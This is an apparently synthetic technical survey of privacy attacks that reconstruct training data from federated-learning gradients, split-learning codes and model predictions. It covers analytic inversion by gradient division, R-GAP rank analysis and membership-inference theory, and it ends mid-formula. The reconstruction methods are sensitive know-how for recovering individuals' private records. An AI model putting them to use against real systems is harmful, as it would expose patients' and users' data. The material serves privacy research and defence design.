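# Gradient-based and output-based model inversion: what an adversary learns from gradients and from predictions

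## Which messages each training protocol reveals, and to whom

Model inversion attacks reconstruct private data, such as a face or a typed message, from what a machine-learning system reveals in training or in use. In one line of research, the attacker queries or inspects a finished model and works from its predictions. In another, the attacker takes part in training, usually as the coordinating server, and works from gradients that other participants computed on their own data. Some systems also split a model between two computers, and an attacker can work from the numbers that pass between the two halves.

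Researchers differ on whether to treat attacks on gradients and attacks on trained models as one subject. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, use "model inversion" only for attacks on a trained model and treat "gradient inversion" as a related field. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, consider leaks through a system's weights, outputs and gradients together. They expect gradients to reveal more about individual examples, because a gradient reflects only a small batch of data, whereas the weights reflect the whole training set. That is plausible for a gradient that one client computed on one photograph, but in many training protocols only the client sees such a gradient.

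### A small classifier and what it emits

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained a small one that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The input $x$ is an image of 784 pixels. It passes through two hidden layers of 200 units each and then an output layer:

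$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x+b_1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h_1+b_2),\quad z=W_3h_2+b_3,\quad p=\mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the ten scores in $z$, the logits, into probabilities that add up to one. The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ together hold 199,210 weights, written $\theta$.

The prediction is what the model returns for an input: the probabilities $p$, the logits $z$, or only the most probable label. If two parties split the model after its first hidden layer, the first party sends $h_1$, an intermediate code of 200 numbers, to the second. In split learning, this code is called smashed data, and the layer where the model is split is called the cut layer.

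Training also requires a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. For an image whose true label is $y$, a common choice is $\ell=-\log p_y$, which is small when the model gives the right digit a high probability. The parameter gradient is the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight, $g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta g$.

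For a single image, the prediction has at most 10 numbers, the code 200 and the parameter gradient 199,210. These counts exaggerate the difference in information, because the same 784 pixels and one label determine every entry of the gradient. As McMahan and colleagues point out, an update can never contain more information than the data used to compute it. A client that averages the gradient over 100 images still sends 199,210 numbers, which combine the contributions of all 100 images, whereas 100 predictions or codes remain separate.

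### Two derivatives called "gradient"

The parameter gradient is a message that one party computes on private data and sends to another. An attacker who does not receive it cannot work it out.

The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output or loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$. It shows which pixels to brighten or darken to make the model more confident that the image is, for instance, a 7. Anyone who holds the weights can compute it for any image they like, without private data and without help from anyone. When Zhou and colleagues list "white-box gradients" among the requirements of many face-reconstruction attacks, they mean input gradients. Such attacks are output matching: the attacker looks for an input $\hat x$ that solves

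$$\min_{\hat x}\ \mathcal L(f_\theta(\hat x),y)+\lambda R(\hat x)$$

where $y$ is an output that the attacker has observed or wants, and $R$ penalises images that look unnatural. The input gradient only steers the search. Whatever the attacker learns about private data comes from the weights, which training on that data shaped, or from an observed output. A white-box attack on a finished model therefore involves no parameter gradient from the private data at all.

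Gradient matching has a different target. The attacker holds $g$ and looks for an image and label that would have produced it:

$$\min_{\hat x,\hat y}\ \lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(\hat x),\hat y)-g\rVert^2$$

The 2019 attack "Deep Leakage from Gradients" works this way. The attacker also differentiates with respect to the candidate image to improve it, so the attack uses both derivatives, but only $g$ comes from the victim. The attacker needs the weights as well as the gradient to evaluate the formula, and in ordinary federated training the server has both.

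Attackers who work from predictions differ in how much of the model they can access. White-box attackers have the weights. For each input they submit, black-box attackers see only the model's scores, and label-only attackers see only the predicted label. Any of them may also have auxiliary data that resemble the private data and serve as a prior on what a plausible reconstruction looks like. For example, an attacker who wants to reconstruct faces can train an image generator on public photographs and search only among the images it can produce.

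### One particular record, or a typical member of a class

A successful attack can reconstruct either a record or a class. Record reconstruction recovers one private example, such as a particular patient's X-ray or a sentence someone typed. Class reconstruction produces something typical of a class without recovering any particular training example. For the digit classifier, the result is a generic 7, which harms nobody. In a face recogniser, each class is a person, so the result shows what that person looks like. The first prediction-based attacks on faces, in 2015, were class reconstructions, and Zhou and colleagues describe the output of most later image attacks as a class or identity prototype.

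Gradient and code attacks are usually used to recover a particular record, because the message they start from was computed from particular records. Prediction attacks can also recover a particular record if the attacker obtains the probabilities a model returned for someone else's input. Much of the apparent contrast between gradients and predictions therefore comes from differences in what the attacker is trying to recover, which the usual measures make easy to overlook.

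To assess a reconstructed record, researchers compare it with the original pixel by pixel. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is $10\log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$ decibels, so an error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an error of 0.001 gives 30 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. In *Dealing Doubt*, Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) warn that both measures often fail to capture the meaning of what an attacker has recovered, and so can miss subtle but significant leakage. They find measures such as LPIPS more promising, which compare the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. They also describe a generous convention in the gradient literature, where an attack generally counts as successful if it recovers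 at least one image from a batch.

For attacks that reconstruct a class, researchers train a separate classifier and report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that it assigns to the intended class, because there is no single original to compare with. This measures whether the class is recognisable, so a realistic face that resembles none of the training photographs can still count as a success. For text, token recovery is the share of the private words or word pieces that the attacker recovers. Some papers ignore their order, while scores such as BLEU and ROUGE also count matching runs of words. A 30 dB reconstruction cannot be compared directly with a 90% attack accuracy, because the two metrics have no common scale.

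### A participant who only looks

Most of the comparison between channels assumes an honest-but-curious party. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) defines an honest-but-curious server as one that follows the protocol honestly but tries to learn as much as possible from the messages it receives. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), such a server can inspect everything that clients send it in all rounds, and an honest-but-curious client can inspect everything that the server sends it in the rounds it joins, but neither can tamper with training. A malicious server can also break the protocol, for example by sending out doctored weights that make one record stand out from its batch.

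### FedSGD and FedAvg

Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay with their owners, typically phones or hospitals. McMahan and colleagues introduced both of the standard forms. In a round of FedSGD the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ computes the average gradient $g_k$ over all $n_k$ of its examples and sends it back. The server then updates

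$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,g_k$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples. This is the most exposed arrangement in the family. The server receives each client's gradient separately and knows the exact weights at which the client computed it. If a client has only one example, the message concerns one record.

The other clients see less than the server does. A client that joins two consecutive rounds can subtract the old weights from the new ones and, if it knows the learning rate $\eta$, recover the average gradient of everyone who took part. In a two-hospital project, each hospital can then remove its own contribution and learn nearly as much as the server. In training for a phone keyboard, a round may include ten thousand users, and a client recovers only the average over all of them.

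FedAvg reduces communication by having each client take several training steps on its own data before returning the resulting weights. A client with 600 images that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 steps. The server can compute the sum of those steps from the weights before the first step and after the last, but it doesn't see the weights in between, at which the other steps were computed. With one pass and a single batch containing all the client's data, FedAvg is identical to FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with FedAvg than with synchronised gradient descent, so efficiency was reason enough to adopt it, regardless of its effect on privacy.

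"Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data" noted in 2016 that updates could leak information about a user's data. If a model's inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user has entered. Bonawitz and colleagues made the same point about keyboard models, which commonly have weights that each correspond to one vocabulary word. The gradient for a word's weights is non-zero only if that word occurs in the user's text, so an adversary who sees the gradient can read off the words without a search.

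### Secure aggregation

The server does not need individual updates, because the formula above uses only their weighted sum. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server this sum and nothing else. In the simplest version by Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose that A, B and C hold 5, 9 and 2, and that all calculations are modulo 100. A and B agree on 37, A and C on 81, and B and C on 64. A sends $5+37+81=23$, B sends $9-37+64=36$, and C sends $2-81-64=57$. Each number looks random by itself, but their sum is 116, which is 16 modulo 100, the same as $5+9+2$. Real clients do this with every entry of the update, after rounding the entries to integers.

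If a phone loses its connection, the masks no longer cancel. The protocol therefore uses secret sharing: each client splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and distributes them, so that any $t$ clients together can rebuild it. But if a slow phone's message arrives just after the server has counted it as dropped out and rebuilt its masks, even a server that follows the protocol can remove them and read the update. To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues have each client add a second, private mask. For each client, the server may collect the pieces for only one kind of mask, depending on whether the client dropped out or finished, and honest clients never hand over both. This is safe against an honest-but-curious server as long as $t$ exceeds half the number of clients. If the server may falsely report who dropped out, $t$ must exceed two thirds of that number.

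In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) proved that the server learns users' inputs only in aggregate. With about a thousand users, each sending a million 16-bit values, clients sent 1.73 times as much data as they would have without protection. The original design pairs every client with every other. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the later SecAgg+ pairs each client with only a few neighbours, which cuts the server's communication from order $N^2$ to order $N\log N$ for $N$ clients.

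Under secure aggregation, the server still sees the sum. In the keyboard example, it learns that somebody in the group wrote a given word, but not who. Adding up records also does not hide what they have in common. Li and colleagues gave attackers gradients from batches in which every record shared a sensitive trait, and larger batches made the trait easier to infer. Secure aggregation adds no noise to the sum, so it does not by itself provide differential privacy, which bounds any one record's influence on what a system releases.

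### Models in two halves

Split learning keeps the raw data at the client but moves most of the computation to the server. In *Split learning for health* (2018), Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues proposed it for hospitals. The client runs its images through the first layers and sends the resulting code $h$ and the labels to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, and returns its derivative with respect to the code, $\partial\ell/\partial h$. The client uses this to update its own layers. Split learning is attractive because it requires less computation from clients. In a comparison with 100 clients, each needed 0.15 teraflops, against 29.4 under federated learning.

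The returned message is the third quantity that papers call a gradient. It is a derivative with respect to the code, and the server sends it to the client who owns the data, so the client learns nothing new about its own images. The most useful message to a curious server is the code, which it receives separately for each record, with the label attached. The server could also compute parameter gradients for its own layers, but these follow entirely from the code and label it already has. It doesn't have the client's weights, so it cannot directly test whether a candidate image would produce the observed code. Another client may well have those weights, because in the original sequential form each client passes its updated layers to the next.

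To keep the labels private too, Vepakomma and colleagues use a U-shaped network, in which the client holds the first and last layers and the server holds the middle. The server sends its output back to the client, who computes the loss and returns a derivative so that the server can continue backpropagation. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models need this form because they learn to predict the next token. Their labels are the input text shifted by one token, so a client that sends labels to the server has sent the text. The U-shaped network doubles the communication, and the server still receives a code for every record.

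Split federated learning lets clients work in parallel and needs two servers. In *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020), the main server receives codes and labels, as in ordinary split learning, while a "fed server" collects each client's updated first layers, averages them and sends the average back. The main server does not receive the client-side weights, and the fed server does not receive the codes. Thapa and colleagues argued that the main server is very unlikely to recover data if the client's layers are large enough, but conceded that the risk can be high if they are small. The separation also fails if the main server colludes with the fed server or with a single client, since every client receives the averaged first layers. The main server then has both the codes and the corresponding weights.

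In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data about the same people. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank and an online shop that build a credit score together. One "active" party holds the labels and, in the variant that *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) calls splitVFL, some features as well. During training, the active party sends a customer's ID, and each "passive" party replies with a code computed from its own columns of data. The active party combines the codes to make a prediction, then returns to each passive party the derivative of the loss with respect to its code. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) describes the active party making the same request for codes at prediction time, so the exposure continues for as long as the model is in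 use, whereas parameter gradients are no longer sent once training ends.

### Sharing only predictions

Participants in federated training can also share logits instead of gradients or weights. In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), each participant designs its own model, and all have access to a public dataset. In each round, the participants send a server their logits on the public examples, and the server returns the average. Each participant trains its model to match that average, then trains it on its own private data. In the experiments, ten participants gained about 20% in test accuracy over working alone, using 5,000 public examples per round.

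For a ten-class model, that comes to 50,000 numbers per client per round, all of them predictions for public inputs. Private data affect these predictions only indirectly, because each client's model has been trained on its private records. The server sees each client's predictions but has no model weights, and the other clients see only the average prediction for each input.

A prediction service reveals even less to an outside user, who submits inputs and receives labels or probabilities as often as the operator permits. The operator sees the raw inputs, which splitting the model at prediction time is supposed to prevent. An outsider can also have access to the model itself. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* observes that a federated model may end up on hundreds of millions of devices, and whoever fully controls one of them has the weights.

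The table applies when everyone is honest but curious and nobody colludes. "Predictions" in the fourth column means the finished model's predictions for inputs the user chose.

| Protocol | Server sees | A client sees | Outside user sees | One record or a sum | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | Each client's parameter gradient | Shared weights, each round it joins | Predictions, or weights if the model ships to devices | Server: sum over one client's records. Client: sum over all clients | Server and clients, all of them |
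| FedAvg | Each client's weight change after several steps | Shared weights, each round it joins | As above | As above, and also summed over steps | Server and clients, all of them |
| FedAvg with secure aggregation | Sum of the clients' weight changes | Shared weights, each round it joins | As above | Sum over many clients | Server and clients, all of them |
| Split learning, labels at server | Code and label | Derivatives for its own codes; in sequential training, the previous client's layers | Predictions | Server: one record | Server: later layers. Client: first layers |
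| Split learning, U-shaped | Code, and the derivative at its last layer | Server's output and derivatives for its own records | Predictions | Server: one record | Server: middle layers. Client: both ends |
| Split federated learning, labels at server | Main server: code and label. Fed server: each client's weight change | Derivatives for its own codes; averaged first layers | Predictions | Main server: one record. Fed server: sum over one client's records | Main server: later layers. Fed server and clients: first layers |
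| Vertical federated learning | Active party: a code from each passive party | Passive party: derivatives for its own codes | Predictions | Active party: one record | Each party: its own part |
| Logit-sharing federated learning | Each client's logits on public data | Average logits on public data | Predictions | No private record directly; the combined effect of a client's training data | Server: none. Client: its own model |
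| Prediction service | Operator: the user's input | No clients | Predictions | Outside user: the combined effect of all training data | Operator only |

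## What can be proved about gradients and predictions

If a client computes a gradient on a single record, whoever receives that gradient can often recover the record exactly with one division. A prediction on the same record is usually consistent with a huge number of possible records. Once the client averages gradients over several records, the division no longer recovers a record, and it becomes much harder to prove that gradients reveal more than predictions.

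### Recovering a record by division

In a fully connected layer with a bias, unit $i$ computes $a_i=W_ix+b_i$, where $W_i$ is row $i$ of the weight matrix. The loss depends on $W_i$ and $b_i$ only through $a_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_i}\,x^\top=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i}\,x^\top$$

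Raising the bias by a small amount raises $a_i$ by the same amount, while raising the weight on input $x_j$ by that amount raises $a_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. The weight's gradient is therefore $x_j$ times the bias's gradient. Since the client sends both, the attacker recovers $x$ by dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient.

In the digit classifier described earlier, an attacker can recover all 784 pixels from the gradients of any one of the 200 first-layer units, provided its bias gradient isn't zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for this image passes no gradient back, so the attacker picks another. The attacker doesn't need a search, auxiliary data or the model's weights. Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, trace the observation to a 2018 paper by Phong and colleagues, and note that removing the bias disables this version of the attack.

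A model with a single unit shows how a prediction differs from a gradient. Let $p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, with $w=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$. The private record is $x=(2,3)$ with label $y=1$. Then $a=2-3=-1$ and the prediction is $p=0.269$. An attacker who sees this prediction and knows the weights can undo $\sigma$ but learns only that $x_1-x_2=-1$, because the records $(0,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(500,501)$ all produce 0.269.

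For the logistic loss, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $p-y$, the prediction minus the label. The gradient here is $-0.731$ for the bias and $(-1.462,-2.193)$ for the weights, and dividing the weight entries by the bias entry gives the input, $(2,3)$. The attacker can also recover the prediction from the bias entry. Since the entry is negative, the label must be 1, and adding 1 to $-0.731$ gives a prediction of 0.269.

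### Averaging over a batch

Suppose the client has a second record, $(0,1)$ with label 0. The model again computes $a=-1$ and $p=0.269$, so this record contributes $0.269$ to the bias gradient and $(0,0.269)$ to the weight gradients. The client sends the averages, $-0.231$ for the bias and $(-0.731,-0.962)$ for the weights. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives about $(3.16,4.16)$, which matches neither record.

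An attacker who received predictions would get one for each record. Here both happen to be 0.269, so each record must lie on the line $x_2=x_1+1$. The averaged gradient and the two predictions don't determine the pair of records, even together. Private records $(3,4)$ with label 1 and $(e,e+1)$, or about $(2.72,3.72)$, with label 0 would have produced exactly the same averaged gradient and predictions.

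The point $(3.16,4.16)$ is still informative, because it lies on the line through the two records. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, showed that this always happens. Write $\delta_i^{(k)}$ for the contribution of record $k$ to the bias gradient of unit $i$. Dividing that unit's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives

$$u_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,x^{(k)},\qquad \alpha_{ik}=\frac{\delta_i^{(k)}}{\sum_m\delta_i^{(m)}},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_{ik}=1$$

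An affine combination is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. In the example, the weights are 1.58 for $(2,3)$ and $-0.58$ for $(0,1)$. The result lies on the line through the two records, but the negative weight puts it outside the segment between them.

Earlier attacks used a weaker fact, that the undivided rows of the gradient are linear combinations of the inputs. This doesn't narrow down the two records above, because linear combinations of $(2,3)$ and $(0,1)$ fill the whole plane. The affine version narrows the plane to the line through both records, which an attacker can find from two units. For example, a unit to which both records contributed equally would give their midpoint, $(1,2)$, which together with $(3.16,4.16)$ determines the line.

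The reduction in unknowns is much larger for images. Eight images of digits have $8\times784=6{,}272$ unknown pixels. If the attacker knows the seven-dimensional affine space that contains them, each image has only seven unknown coordinates, or 56 in all. Bouros and Liavas find these coordinates by gradient matching within the space. Without added noise, the attacker can usually also infer the batch size from the rank of the gradient matrix. *SPEAR++* (2025) explains how, under favourable conditions, an attacker can recover every record in a batch exactly by exploiting the zeros that ReLU leaves in the gradient.

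### Counting equations and ranks

Each entry of a gradient gives one equation about the private data. A batch of $B$ records, each with $d$ inputs and a label, has $B(d+1)$ unknowns, so a gradient with $M$ entries can identify the batch only if $B(d+1)\le M$ (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2022, *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*). For the digit classifier, with 784 pixels and 199,210 weights, this means a batch can have at most 253 images.

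Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because the equations may be redundant or in the wrong place. For example, most image models use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and reuse the same weights at every position. The gradient for each weight is then a sum over all these positions. This sum mixes parts of a single image together, much as a batch mixes several records, so simple division can't recover the input.

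R-GAP, the method of Zhu and Blaschko, handles these layers by working backwards from the model's output. At each layer, the attacker collects linear equations about that layer's input. The gradient supplies one equation per weight. Having already reconstructed the layer's output, the attacker can also undo the activation function and use $Wx=a$, which gives one equation per output number. Zhu and Blaschko add what they call virtual constraints. If an earlier layer turned its input into a larger set of numbers, those numbers cannot vary independently, which restricts the inputs of the layers that follow. Their rank analysis index for a layer is the number of unknowns minus the number of constraints:

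$$\text{index}=|x|-|W|-|a|-|V|$$

Here $|x|$ is the size of the layer's input, $|W|$ the number of weights, $|a|$ the number of outputs and $|V|$ the number of virtual constraints. Complete recovery is impossible if the index is positive, and possible if it is negative and the equations are independent.

A first layer that receives a colour image of $32\times32$ pixels has 3,072 inputs. If it applies 12 kernels of $5\times5\times3$ weights at every second pixel, it has 900 weights and $16\times16\times12=3{,}072$ outputs, so the index is $-900$. With six kernels, it has 450 weights and 1,536 outputs, and the index rises to 1,086. The attacker can then no longer recover the whole image, however many weights the later layers have.

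Zhu and Blaschko's experiments showed that the index predicted reconstruction error well and that a network's architecture matters more than its number of weights. They tested five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Two networks whose worst layers scored $-484$ and $-208$ gave mean squared errors of $4.2\times10^{-9}$ and $2.7\times10^{-4}$, which are hard or impossible to see. Two with a score of 405 gave errors of 0.056 and 0.063, and one with a score of 316 gave 0.013. In ResNet-18, a larger network, cutting a connection that the index marked as critical nearly tripled the reconstruction error without reducing classification accuracy, whereas cutting a non-critical connection made no noticeable difference.

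Equation counting also misses cases in which two different records produce the same gradient. Zhu and Blaschko call these twin data. Without its bias, the one-unit model above produces the gradient $(-0.358,-0.119)$ for the record $(3,1)$ with label 1. The smaller record $(1.10,0.37)$ with the same label produces the same gradient, because the model gives its label a lower probability and the larger error offsets the smaller inputs. If the model had a bias, the gradient with respect to it would differ between the two records, at $-0.119$ and $-0.324$. For this loss, the ambiguity arises only if the model already classifies the record correctly. This may be one reason gradient matching fails more often after some training.

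Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, refine the index by using the rank of each layer's equations instead of their number. They also drop the virtual constraints, which they think are redundant if the attacker solves all the layers jointly. When a layer's equations have several solutions, they choose among them by gradient matching. Both methods require an activation function that is at least piecewise invertible. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) avoids this requirement by relying on the gradient equations.

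R-GAP and the method of Chen and Campbell each reconstruct a single image. Wang and colleagues proved that one gradient can be enough to reconstruct a batch, even if the model is untrained and the attacker has no prior knowledge of what the data look like. Earlier researchers had suspected that gradients alone were insufficient, because their attacks failed without such knowledge.

The proof starts with a network that has one wide hidden layer, with random weights $w_j$ leading into unit $j$. The gradient for that unit's output weight is approximately

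$$g_j\approx\sum_k r_k\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x^{(k)})$$

where $\sigma$ is now any of several common activation functions and $r_k$ is the model's error on record $k$. Every unit thus samples the same unknown function at a different random point. With enough samples, the attacker can estimate the function's average third derivative, which is a weighted sum of the terms $x^{(k)}\otimes x^{(k)}\otimes x^{(k)}$. Factoring an ordinary matrix leaves many possible answers, but this three-dimensional array has only one decomposition if the records are linearly independent. The attacker computes it and obtains the records and their labels.

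The required width grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs and also depends on the batch size. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues first let the server choose the weights of the earlier layers, which an honest-but-curious server is not allowed to do, and then extend the argument to randomly initialised weights. They also note that gradient matching is NP-complete in general, even for one record, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The easy cases rely on helpful structure in the layer, such as a bias whose gradient the server can divide by.

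### An inequality between gradients and predictions

*Breaching FedMD* (Takahashi, Liu and Liu, 2023) offers a proof, based on mutual information, that a gradient always reveals at least as much as a prediction. The mutual information $I(x;m)$ measures how much a message $m$ reduces uncertainty about the private input $x$, on average. According to the data processing inequality, a message $m'$ computed from $m$ without using $x$ again cannot contain more information about $x$ than $m$ does, so $I(x;m')\le I(x;m)$.

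Their proposition concerns a network whose last layer is fully connected and has a bias. Let $h$ be the input to that layer, $p$ the prediction, and $A$ and $b$ the layer's weights and bias. If the bias gradient is not zero everywhere, then

$$I\!\left(x;\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial A},\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b}\right)\ \ge\ I(x;h)\ \ge\ I(x;p)$$

Dividing the last layer's weight gradients by its bias gradients gives $h$, so the gradients carry at least as much information about $x$ as $h$ does. The model computes $p$ from $h$ alone, so $p$ can carry no more information about $x$ than $h$ does, and therefore no more than the gradients do.

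With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the last layer's bias gradient for a single record equals the vector of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the true class. Only that entry is negative, so the attacker can identify the label, add the 1 back and recover the complete prediction. Dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradients by the matching bias gradients recovers the intermediate code that enters the layer, so for one record the layer's gradient is at least as informative as that code.

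This proof holds only for a single record. In a batch, dividing the last layer's gradients returns a blend of the different values of $h$, so the first step fails. The ordering can also reverse. The one-unit model's gradient has three entries however many records the client averages, and three numbers don't in general determine 100 separate predictions. In a large network with a small batch, the gradient may well determine all the predictions, but proving it requires a separate argument.

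Mutual information can also be a poor measure of the difference. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019) explain in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* that $I(x;f(x))$ is infinite if $x$ is continuous and $f$ is a continuous function that isn't constant. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) notes that this holds for networks with many common activation functions, including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. Both sides of the inequality are then infinite, so it doesn't show whether the gradient reveals more. Infinite mutual information also doesn't guarantee that the attacker can recover the record. In the one-unit model, the prediction reveals $x_1-x_2$ to unlimited precision, which counts as infinitely many bits, but leaves the attacker with an entire line of possible records.

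Real computers store finitely many values, so the mutual information is finite in practice, a case that *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) treats. The inequality may still not separate the two messages. Suppose the mapping from images to logits is injective on a finite collection, meaning that no two images produce the same logits. The logits then identify the image perfectly in principle, and both sides of the inequality equal the full entropy of the collection. An attacker may still have no practical way to recover the image from the logits.

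Cvitkovic and Koliander propose a finite substitute that measures, roughly, how far a function is from being invertible, and it has its own data processing inequality. But their formula fails when the output has more numbers than the input, as a parameter gradient usually does, so the measure would need further work before it could be used to rank gradients against predictions.

The most serious limitation is that the prediction in the proposition is for the private record itself. Takahashi and colleagues present the proposition while studying FedMD, the logit-sharing protocol, but FedMD clients never send predictions for private records, so it does not apply to the protocol they attack. They acknowledge that their attacker obtains nothing computed directly from the private dataset and can reconstruct only a typical image of each class.

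A client's private data determine its trained weights, and those weights determine its logits on public inputs, so sending the logits can reveal no more about the data than sending the same model's weights would. This doesn't establish whether FedMD or federated averaging reveals more, because the two protocols train different weights.

### Information an attacker can actually use

Mutual information assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but someone who can't decrypt them learns nothing. Decryption makes the information usable, which the paper describes as invalidating the data processing inequality, the rule that processing can't increase information. *Data Checklist* (2024) better describes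 processing as making existing information easier to use without creating any, so the inequality still holds for mutual information but doesn't apply to usable information.

Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients*, apply this idea to federated learning. They fix a family of attack models, $\mathcal V$, that the attacker can afford to run. The usable information in a gradient is the improvement that it brings to the best model in that family:

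$$I_{\mathcal V}(G\to P)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f[\varnothing](P)]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f[G](P)]$$

Here $P$ is a private attribute, such as gender, $f[G](P)$ is the probability that the attack model gives to the true attribute after seeing the gradient $G$, and $f[\varnothing](P)$ is the probability it gives without $G$. If the gradient raises this probability from 50% to 90% for every record, the usable information is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bits. A different family of attacks could give a different figure for the same gradient.

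Mo and colleagues compare this to a reader judging the sentiment of an online review. A classifier's prediction cannot contain more information about the sentiment than the review itself, but a reader with limited time or skill may learn more from the prediction. Similarly, a prediction can be more useful to an attacker than a gradient. Suppose a hospital computes one averaged gradient on 100 X-rays. Even if the gradient determines every image in principle, the attacker may have no feasible way to recover them. With 100 separate predictions, anyone could see which images the model classified as abnormal.

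For one record and a fully connected layer with a bias, this caveat hardly matters, because division takes almost no computation. It matters more in convolutional networks, where success can depend on the attacker's choice of method. Zhu and Blaschko tested gradient matching and R-GAP on LeNet, a small convolutional network. With sigmoid activations, gradient matching reached a mean squared error of $3.7\times10^{-8}$ and R-GAP reached $1.1\times10^{-4}$. With leaky ReLU, the error of gradient matching rose to 0.052 while that of R-GAP fell to $1.5\times10^{-10}$, so testing this second network only with gradient matching would have made it seem far safer than it was.

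Mo and colleagues also explain why it is hard to apply the data processing inequality to a whole gradient. In a forward pass, each layer depends only on the one before. But a layer's gradient depends on the next layer's gradient, the previous layer's activations and the current weights, so the computation doesn't form a simple chain. Takahashi and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the last layer. When Mo and colleagues measured usable information layer by layer, they found that fully connected layers usually contained the most, and that aggregating gradients reduced it significantly.

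### Whether weights reveal more than the loss

The best-known theoretical argument that predictions are enough comes from membership inference, where an adversary who already has a record tries to learn whether it was in a finished model's training set. This is a narrower problem than reconstruction, and the dispute is about trained weights rather than a fresh gradient from one client. But it still tests whether seeing inside a model helps the adversary.

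Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that, under certain assumptions, it doesn't. They assume that training produces the weights $\theta$ with probability

$$P(\theta\mid r_1,\dots,r_n)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,r_i)\Big)$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the training records and the temperature $T$ describes how random training is. Weights with a low training loss are thus more likely, and nothing else about the weights matters. To decide whether a record $r$ was in the training set, the attacker asks how much more probable the observed weights are if it was. (Differential privacy puts a limit on this same ratio.) The terms for all the other records cancel, leaving the score

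$$s=\frac{\tau(r)-\ell(\theta,r)}{T}$$

where $\tau(r)$ is, roughly, the loss one would expect on $r$ from a model trained on the other records but not on $r$. If $T=1$, such models typically have a loss of 2 on the record and the model under attack has a loss of 0.5, the score is 1.5. Starting from even odds, the attacker should be 82% confident that the record was in the training set. The weights enter only through $\ell(\theta,r)$, which someone with black-box access can calculate from the probability that the model gives to the true label.

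Later work built on this result. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by a different statistical argument and used it to justify loss-based attacks. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still argues that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones, and it studies only black-box attacks.

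Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, object that the assumed formula doesn't describe stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method that trains most neural networks. The formula fits a special procedure in which the steps shrink towards zero and carefully chosen noise is added. SGD takes steps of a substantial size, and its noise depends on the data and on the shape of the loss around the solution. Using recent theory about where SGD ends up, they derived a new optimal score. It contains the loss, but also terms built from

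$$H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,r)$$

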